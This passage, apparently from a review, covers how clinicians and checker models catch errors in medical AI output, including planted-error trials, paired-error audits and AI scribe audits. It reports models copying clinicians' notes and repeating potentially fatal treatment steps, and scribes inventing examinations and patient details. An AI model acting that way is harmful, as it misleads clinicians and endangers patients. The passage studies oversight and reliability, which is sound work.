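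The quantity s + c − 1 measures how well a reviewer separates wrong replies from right ones, and it is zero for someone who flags at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately, because the variance rises steeply as this quantity shrinks. If 5% of replies are wrong, a reviewer who passes everything is 95% accurate, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that the quantity is large. When Choi and colleagues had models check each other's exam answers, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so passing every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Measuring Claude's error rates well enough to correct for them would have required four times as many human-checked answers as having people grade a random sample directly.

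*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker in a system for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of error. The paper argues that when such a checker flags nothing, the result cannot bound the true error rate without independent human data. Those data are needed to establish the checker's sensitivity to individual errors. If that sensitivity were known to be 20%, no flags in 3,000 replies would put the error rate below 0.5%.

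### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, a developer can plant errors in replies that a panel has confirmed are good, for example by changing "six caplets in 24 hours" to "twelve" or deleting the question about the last dose. The developer then mixes these replies into the review queue and counts how many the reviewers flag. If they catch 30 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. In the example with a 4% flag rate, the estimated true error rate ranges from 4.2% to 6.7% because of that uncertainty alone.

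The method works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and they are probably easier. A changed number may contradict the rest of the reply, whereas a model's own mistake usually fits the text around it. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the true rate in the example is 10.3%, twice the estimate. The people who plant errors may also overlook the same kinds of error as the reviewers. Planting real errors from earlier tests helps, but this leaves out the kinds of error that nobody found in those tests.

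Reviewers may read more carefully if they know that some errors are planted. This doesn't distort the estimate if the planted and real errors are in the same queue, because the reviewers read both with the same care. But the result is weak evidence of how well the same clinicians will catch errors in routine work after release.

When two clinicians grade every reply independently, the developer can estimate their sensitivity without planting errors. Suppose clinician A finds 30 confirmed errors and clinician B finds 24, 18 of which A also found. A's sensitivity is then about 18/24 = 75%, so there are probably about 30/0.75 = 40 errors in all, of which the two clinicians found 36. This assumes that the errors A misses are no harder for B to find than the ones A catches. They are usually harder, which makes 75% too high and 40 too low.

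### Testing reliability

Reliability has to be tested separately. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI in medical software distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance.

Xiao and colleagues tested repeatability by asking their questions again about ten days later. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini and 84.7% with Grok. The companies could have updated the models in between, so some of the inconsistency may not be random. Comparing two runs will also often fail to reveal inconsistency. If a model gets a question wrong on 20% of runs, two runs will agree 68% of the time.

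For *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (2025), Shyr, Ren and colleagues ran three older models 100 times on each of 608 cases with each of five prompts, producing 912,000 outputs. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, was the most consistent in meaning across prompts. But the researchers compared the answers' meaning with software, which can miss a crucial "no". Clinicians should judge whether two answers would lead a patient to do the same thing.

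In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 questions. Wind and colleagues scored how stable answers were across repeated runs, from 0 to 100. Correct answers averaged 94.9 and high-risk errors averaged 87.8, so a developer could not reliably find high-risk errors by looking for unstable answers.

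Rewording a question tests whether a model's answer is reproducible. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tried up to ten rewordings of each of 200 exam questions on 16 small open models, after a clinician checked that the meaning was unchanged. For 15% to 37% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. The model with the lowest rate, 15%, answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, so part of its stability came from being consistently wrong. Reframing the question or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones caused the most changes, which is worrying for a model that patients will use. Alkaeed and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reordering clinical information changed performance by 5% to 18%.

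Some larger models are much more consistent. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to 97.3% of questions after rewording, compared with 43.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Patients may also insist on a wrong diagnosis. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated such patients. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%. Average accuracy varied by less than one point between repeated runs, so repeating the test alone would not have revealed the weakness.

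Measuring reliability across patient groups requires enough cases from each group. If 6.4% of 3,000 random cases concern children, finding no errors in those 192 cases only shows that the error rate for children is probably below about 1.6%. Error rates can also vary by language. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared six models on the same cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 did about equally well in both, but some of the other models were materially worse in Polish.

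Each new version needs its own test. Overall scores can be nearly identical between versions. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, ChatGPT-5.2 scored only about 2% higher than GPT-4o on China's 2024 medical licensing exam, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1% lower than its predecessor. But a similar or better overall score can hide new failures. On the biology tasks in *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, GPT-5.2 did much better overall than GPT-3.5 but 50% worse at working out where enzymes cut DNA. Developers should run both versions on the same cases and have clinicians read every answer that changed from right to wrong. They should also record the exact version, because "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved quite differently, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target*.

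### When clinicians and the model make the same mistakes

If a clinician will check the model's advice, a hospital needs to know whether the clinician can correctly handle the cases the model gets wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a paired-error audit to measure this. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives the same information to a fixed version of the model, and evaluators score both responses against a reference standard.

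Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with a hypothetical hospital and 1,000 cases. They know of no real hospital that has published such an audit.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same case (a double fault) 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of the time. In the hypothetical audit, the double-fault rate is 1.5% (95% interval 0.9% to 2.5%), or 2.1 times the rate expected under independence.

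The clinician is therefore a weaker safeguard than accuracy alone suggests. The clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 60 of the 75 cases (80%) that the model gets wrong. The clinician therefore misses 20% of the model's errors, about twice the 9.5% expected if the two made errors independently. The correlation between their errors is only 0.10, which a hospital might dismiss as negligible.

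Even 80% may be optimistic, because the model's answer may sway a clinician who sees it. The model can also copy the clinician. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. They recommend repeating the audit with clinicians who are using the model.

An excess of double faults can arise because some cases are hard for both the clinician and the model, even if the two reason differently. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and the clinician gets 40% of the hard cases wrong and the model 30%. If their errors are otherwise independent and the overall error rates are the same as before, almost exactly 1.5% of cases are double faults. A hospital that can identify the hard cases could choose not to use the model for them or ask for a second clinician.

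The audit's main practical problem is the number of cases it needs. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if double faults exceed, for example, 1.2 times the expected rate, and treating the result as inconclusive if the interval includes that threshold. With 1,000 cases, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time, because they would need no more than two double faults when seven are expected. With 20,000 cases they would pass 60% of the time, but few hospitals could have experts determine the right answer in that many cases.

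*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that clinicians and models make different errors, though not independent ones. The study compared 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with those of five models, on 2,133 written cases. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, so physicians can correct many of a model's failures. But physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of all cases and in 62% to 70% of those that a model missed. A physician and a model therefore both missed it about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. All five models would have exceeded Amoei and colleagues' suggested threshold.

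When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than two models that were both wrong. This is useful because a disagreement can prompt someone to seek another opinion even if neither answer is right. The models are now old, and the editors who selected the cases may have favoured educational ones, which could partly explain why physicians missed so many.

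People and models can also make different types of errors. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with a language model at extracting data from 49 ultrasound reports. The research assistant was more accurate overall (98.4% against 86.0%) and mostly made data-entry mistakes, such as not splitting a measurement into its three dimensions. The model did best on dates and numbers and worst on fields that required interpretation, so a reviewer with limited time should check those fields first.

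A stronger model may make fewer errors that clinicians can correct. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports 40 cases that physicians first diagnosed without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed four, and most of the senior physicians and most of the less experienced ones also missed each of those four. A majority vote of either group would therefore have caught none of the model's errors, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

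## Reviewing diagnostic and treatment advice: how often clinicians catch errors

In a paired-error audit, the clinician and the model answer separately. But in everyday use, clinicians often see the model's answer before deciding on their own answer, and if the model is wrong, this can make them more likely to make the same mistake.

### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other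 half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participating physicians earned points for each plausible diagnosis, the evidence they gave for and against it, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

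Flawed advice lowered the score by 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) in a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. The adjustment is reasonable because such differences can easily arise by chance with only 22 physicians in each group. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a raw difference of 11.6 points, which is well inside the interval. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3.

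These figures probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they seem to average over all six cases and only three had planted errors. If there was no loss on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice the average, or about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often physicians caught errors. An average of 76.1% over six cases implies that the first diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed cases (or 54%, using the adjusted difference). But NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not have been misled by it. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the group with unaltered advice, those who did were right in only about 40% to 50% of the flawed cases. This estimate counts every right diagnosis as a caught error and is based on only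 66 flawed cases.

### Automation bias or bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. Physicians also make worse decisions when a colleague or a textbook misleads them. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so the trial can't show that physicians defer more to a computer than to a person.

The trial in Pakistan also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point gap may be the benefit that good advice gave the other physicians. In a US trial with a similar scoring scheme (covered in detail below, in the discussion of answering order), physicians using only ordinary references averaged 75%. If the physicians in Pakistan would have done about as well unaided, advice that was wrong half the time hardly lowered their scores. This comparison is only suggestive, because the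 physicians and possibly the cases were different.

The reply is right about what the trial can prove, but the result is just as worrying for a hospital, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if the physician would also have believed a textbook. The remedy does depend on why physicians believed the error. If they trust computers too much, reminding them that models make mistakes might help. If they would believe the same error from any source, they need a quick way to check the claim itself. All the physicians had the 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough.

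Physicians may do worse than this in routine work. A good current model makes serious errors in far fewer than half of cases, so physicians have less reason to be suspicious.

### What a warning signal can do

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light next to each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

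The rating came from three models, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* names as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating advice from its own model. Each gave its confidence in the recommendation, and software averaged the three scores. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

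Averaging can hide one model's lower confidence. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two of the models are 100% confident and the third is 75% confident, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. The light turns red only if the third model's confidence drops below 70%.

The trial's main result doesn't reveal what happens when the signal is wrong. A green light on bad advice could easily do more harm than no light, because it gives the physician a reason to stop checking. Suppose physicians catch 50% of errors without a signal, 80% when the light is red and 30% when it isn't. For 100 wrong recommendations, the results would be:

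| Wrong recommendations marked red | Errors physicians catch |
|---|---|
| 90 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 |

With these numbers, the signal helps only if it is red for more than 40% of the wrong recommendations. It probably does better than that on planted errors, because the models are rating altered advice that perhaps none of them would have given. It may do much worse on natural errors, because different models often make the same ones, as in Wind and colleagues' radiology test, and if all three raters share a mistake, they will be confident in it.

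A hospital that wants to use such a signal should therefore test it on errors the model really made, and report separately how physicians did when the light was misleading. It should also count the good recommendations that got a red light, since physicians may reject some of those. The 7.6 points are the combined effect of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, so a hospital can't assume either would work alone.

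### Earlier evidence from imaging

Researchers had found similar effects with image-reading software before language models became common. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

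In another study from 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases with help from an AI model. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with the biased model as 61.7%, which implies 73.0% without the model. Explanations of the biased predictions raised accuracy to only 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

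Clinicians can also trust a model too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, yet showing them its output didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling clinicians to distrust every suggestion could make this problem worse.

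Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and can't establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems fair. The studies consistently show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but the size of the effect varies widely with the task, the reader and the type of error.

### Who answers first

The order in which the clinician and the model answer affects both. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a skin-diagnosis study with nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. When the AI was wrong, a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians, too, deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own judgement.

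When the clinician answers first, the model may copy that answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use a GPT-4 system in one of two ways. In one group, physicians saw the model's answer to each case before giving their own. In the other, physicians wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them with the case into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently.

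The 58-case analysis that Amoei and colleagues cited comes from this trial. The model listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial and used only 29 cases from each group, so the 3% is a single case.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, confirmed the copying with more data. They used material from the same trial to compare GPT-4o's answers with and without access to the clinician's notes. With the notes, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. They then tested 21 versions and settings of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. When the notes came from an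 expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of that gain came from copying. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often.

Losses varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer reduced its loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Current models may therefore copy diagnoses less than Everett and colleagues' result suggests.

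Dangerous treatment suggestions are harder to eliminate. Lopez and colleagues gave the models notes containing harmful next steps, which clinicians had rated by how serious the harm could be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could cause death. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting still repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%.

A clinician who sees the model repeat their own mistake will naturally take it as confirmation, with no disagreement that might have prompted another look. Lopez and colleagues found two ways to reduce this repetition. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from an average of 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes in the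 three models they tried.

### Why seeing the advice first can still work better

These results seem to favour having the clinician judge first, with the model working separately, but there is also good evidence against this. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's answer first averaged 85% and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 studies that also found a greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI output together than when they judged first.

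This is compatible with judging first being better for catching errors. If a model is usually right, a clinician who defers to it will usually be right too. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases, and clinicians end up with the right answer this often:

| | When the model is right | When the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician sees the advice first | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Clinician judges first | 90% | 60% | 87.0% |

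Clinicians who make their own judgment before seeing the model's advice catch 50% more errors than those who see the advice first, but their overall accuracy is lower because they also reject some good advice. With these numbers, the two methods are equally accurate when the model is right in 80% of cases. Above that, seeing the advice first gives higher average accuracy.

The average is a poor guide if the model's errors are much more dangerous than the clinician's. A hospital that wants the clinician to act as a safeguard should look mainly at the column for wrong advice. If the model is so accurate that deferring to it is nearly always right, the hospital should acknowledge that the clinician's approval adds little protection. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model alone averaged 87%, as high as either group of physicians who used it.

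Their physicians also worked with genuine advice instead of planted errors. Among those who answered before seeing the model's advice, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%. Eleven of the twelve falls were by one point out of four. These results are much more favourable than those of Qazi and colleagues, mainly because the model was usually right.

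### Simulated consultations and working clinics

Comparing clinicians' answers with the model's can overstate how much clinicians copy, because people and models often reach the same wrong answer independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a good way to separate copying from independent agreement. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the physician in only some.

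When the assistant was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestions therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance. Physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, up from 62.3% without it. The cases were unusually hard, the unaided physicians couldn't look anything up, and one of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

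In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a version of Google's system AMIE that questions the patient but gives no individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis and plan, and after the conversation a primary care physician edits or approves them before the patient receives them. Across 60 simulated cases, this arrangement led to better decisions than having nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other physicians question the patient under the same restrictions. The human clinicians were not used to these restrictions, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The study measured the quality of the decisions and did not plant errors, so it is weak evidence of how many mistakes the supervising physicians would catch.

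The best evidence against widespread copying comes from a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed some of the patients and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. If specialists had been copying the reports, their notes for these patients should have looked different from their notes for the others. Software could tell the two sets of notes apart little better than by guessing (F1 0.57, P = 0.81).

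This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that specialists caught the chatbot's errors. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. The reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and openly disagreed in only a few percent. In most of the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. When a specialist would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, the notes can't reveal copying. And if only a few reports contained serious errors, specialists could have copied all of those errors without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

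Pooled trial results don't yet settle whether language models help clinicians. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without a model. Clinicians with a model scored 4.88 points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment (95% interval 0.65 to 9.12), but only two studies contributed to that figure. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from a loss of 31.65 points to a gain of 41.42, so a hospital can't infer whether its own clinicians would benefit. The search also ended in June 2025, so the analysis provides little evidence about current models.

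### When the model checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, instead uses a model called AI Consult to check the findings and plan that clinicians enter after examining a patient. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version in which clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. That is little help to a clinician who doesn't realise anything is wrong. The later version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red alert.

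This arrangement has an advantage when the model overlooks something. If a clinician plans another dose of Tylenol without asking about the last one and AI Consult fails to flag it, the patient is no worse off than without the model, provided that the clinician hasn't become careless because of it. If a model drafts the same plan and the clinician overlooks the problem, the model has created a new danger.

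*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the AI Consult tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. A later trial randomly assigned clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that experienced clinicians, who did not know which visits had used the tool, rated the treatment plans and records from those visits higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of the patients would have recovered anyway, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect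 on deaths or hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin report results from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which examined 1,469 visits at Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from the tool in 115 visits (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final record and 48 did not. If clinicians deliberately rejected all 48, they caught 42% of the harmful recommendations (95% interval about 33% to 51%).

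That is close to the rough estimate of 40% to 50% from the trial with planted errors, but the two are not directly comparable. Some of the 67 may have matched what the clinician already intended to do, as often happened in the Spanish simulation. Many of the clinicians were also probably not physicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* notes that clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, often provide primary care in Kenya. Clinical officers may find it harder than physicians to overrule the model, but they may also gain more from it. In 118 of the visits (8.0%), the advice completely removed an existing risk.

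The studies that measured responses to wrong advice give these results:

| Study | Reviewers | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Right first diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, half of them with planted errors | 90.5% with unaltered advice |
| Mammogram experiment | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46% accuracy, depending on experience | About 80% to 82% with correct suggestions |
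| Biased imaging model | 457 clinicians | 61.7% accuracy | 73.0% without the model |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 physicians | Agreed with the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time | 38.8% when they couldn't see it |
| Kenyan safety study | Primary care clinicians | 58% of harmful recommendations reached the record | None |

### Designing the review

A hospital can't do much about a clinician's general tendency to defer, but it can change the conditions of the review.

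The clinician and the model should usually each answer before seeing the other's answer. That means sending the model the case without the clinician's notes and hiding its answer until the clinician has entered at least a likely diagnosis and a plan. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first also had to show the model their answers, which removed the main benefit of a second opinion, its independence. Separate answers also provide the data for a paired-error audit with almost no extra work. The hospital could require separate answers only for decisions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as stopping a blood thinner, and let clinicians see the advice immediately where the model is reliably better than they are.

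Clinicians can check advice only if they have enough time for each case. Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and many still missed planted errors. At that pace, 200 cases would take about 42 hours. At the 15 seconds that the Chinese specialists spent on a report, 200 would take 50 minutes, but 15 seconds is barely enough to read a plan and too short to check a dose against the patient's kidney function. A hospital should measure how long a proper check takes and set workloads to allow for it, or state openly that clinicians will check only some of the cases.

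Clinicians also need the original facts. In one of Everett and colleagues' cases, the model's output included a fever, although the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual US threshold of 100.4°F. A physician noticed the error because they had the case description. Someone who saw only the model's summary would have had no reason to doubt it. For medical facts, a link to the relevant paragraph of a drug label or guideline is more useful than an explanation from the model, because the explanation may repeat the same mistake. General access to reference sources is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had it and still did worse with flawed advice.

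Finally, the clinician must be able to reject the advice almost as easily as accept it. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial kept full authority over diagnosis, prescribing and referral, and most hospitals would say their clinicians formally have the same authority. But if accepting a plan takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a justification and falling behind with the next patient, a tired clinician will accept some plans they doubt. The hospital could let clinicians reject a plan with one click too and ask for the reason later. It could also give junior staff a senior colleague to call when they disagree with the model, so that they don't have to either overrule it alone or go along with it.

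## Reviewing drafted notes and messages, and using a second model as a checker

A clinician reviewing a suggested diagnosis has one main claim to accept or reject, but a drafted visit note or reply to a patient contains many statements and can also be wrong because of what it leaves out.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Suppose a patient tells a doctor on the phone that they take two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets every six hours, plus a cold remedy at night that also contains acetaminophen. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, writes "every four hours". The doctor may notice the mistake when reading the line, and can check it against the transcript. But if the scribe leaves out the cold remedy, the note still reads well, and the doctor has to remember the remedy unprompted, perhaps after seeing ten other patients.

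To check a note properly, a reviewer needs more than the note:

| Source | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the patient and doctor said, including facts missing from the note | Words the software misheard |
| Audio | Whether the transcript is right | What the doctor saw or felt during an examination |
| Chart | Name, age, known allergies, current prescriptions | Anything new that the patient said |

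The transcript is the most useful of these for finding omissions, but few doctors will read one for every patient, because the transcript of a ten-minute conversation runs to perhaps 1,500 words and takes about six minutes to read.

A clinic may want to delete recordings and transcripts quickly to protect patients' privacy. If it deletes them before the doctor signs the note, the doctor can check the note only against memory and the chart. If it deletes them afterwards, a later reader can still find a wrong birth date by looking at the chart, but can't discover that the note left out a cold remedy the patient mentioned. Nobody can measure how often the scribe leaves things out, and an automated checker has no record of the conversation to compare the note with. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recordings and transcripts until the doctor has signed, and to keep a random sample longer,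 with the patients' consent, for auditing.

### What three AI scribes got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. The team took 102 from public collections of simulated visits and wrote the other 40.

Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, looking for one particular type of error in each of eleven passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. After this, 618 findings remained, many of them duplicates, and 177 notes (31.3%, with a 95% interval of 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one finding.

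The scribes had no access to patients' charts, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. One called a patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

Other errors could easily have harmed a patient. A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead another doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes also wrote up physical examinations for phone calls, including one in which the doctor had said they could not examine the patient.

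The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the checking was. The team had Claude Opus 5 review the possible errors in 115 of the notes again, this time asking whether a reasonable reviewer would want them corrected. The share of those notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate, and a hospital can compare either with a vendor's figure only if the vendor used the same standard.

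Clinicians' checks support the errors that the models accepted, but also suggest that the strict standard rejected many real ones. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. The clinicians also reviewed 13 possible errors, mixed in with these findings, that the models had rated important but rejected. They judged all 13 to be real. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error they are shown.

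Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in hospitals wanting this kind of check. They published their prompts and all 618 findings with the supporting transcript passages, but not the notes or the names of the scribes. They didn't run the same check on doctors' notes from the same consultations, so the census can't show whether the scribes do better or worse than doctors.

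Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings, compared with 76% and 86% of errors in two earlier audits by human reviewers. The difference is probably due to how the findings were checked, not to these scribes leaving out less. The checking models upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, because it is easier to prove that a statement is false than that a missing statement should have been included. The share of notes with at least one omission was 15.4%, close to the 18% in a study where physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

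For doctors who sign such notes, the census suggests reading some parts more closely than others:

- allergies, medicines and doses
- any examination, especially after a phone or video call
- the patient's name and sex, if the scribe didn't get them from the chart
- the diagnosis that the doctor told the patient
- tests and prescriptions that the note records as done, when the doctor only proposed them

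The last of these accounted for 46 findings across all three scribes, and 44 of them were serious enough to affect care. One note recorded an ECG as done when the patient still had to book it.

The census counted errors in the drafts, but nobody tested how many a doctor would catch before signing. A hospital could measure this by planting errors, including omissions, in its own drafts.

### Can a second model find what is missing?

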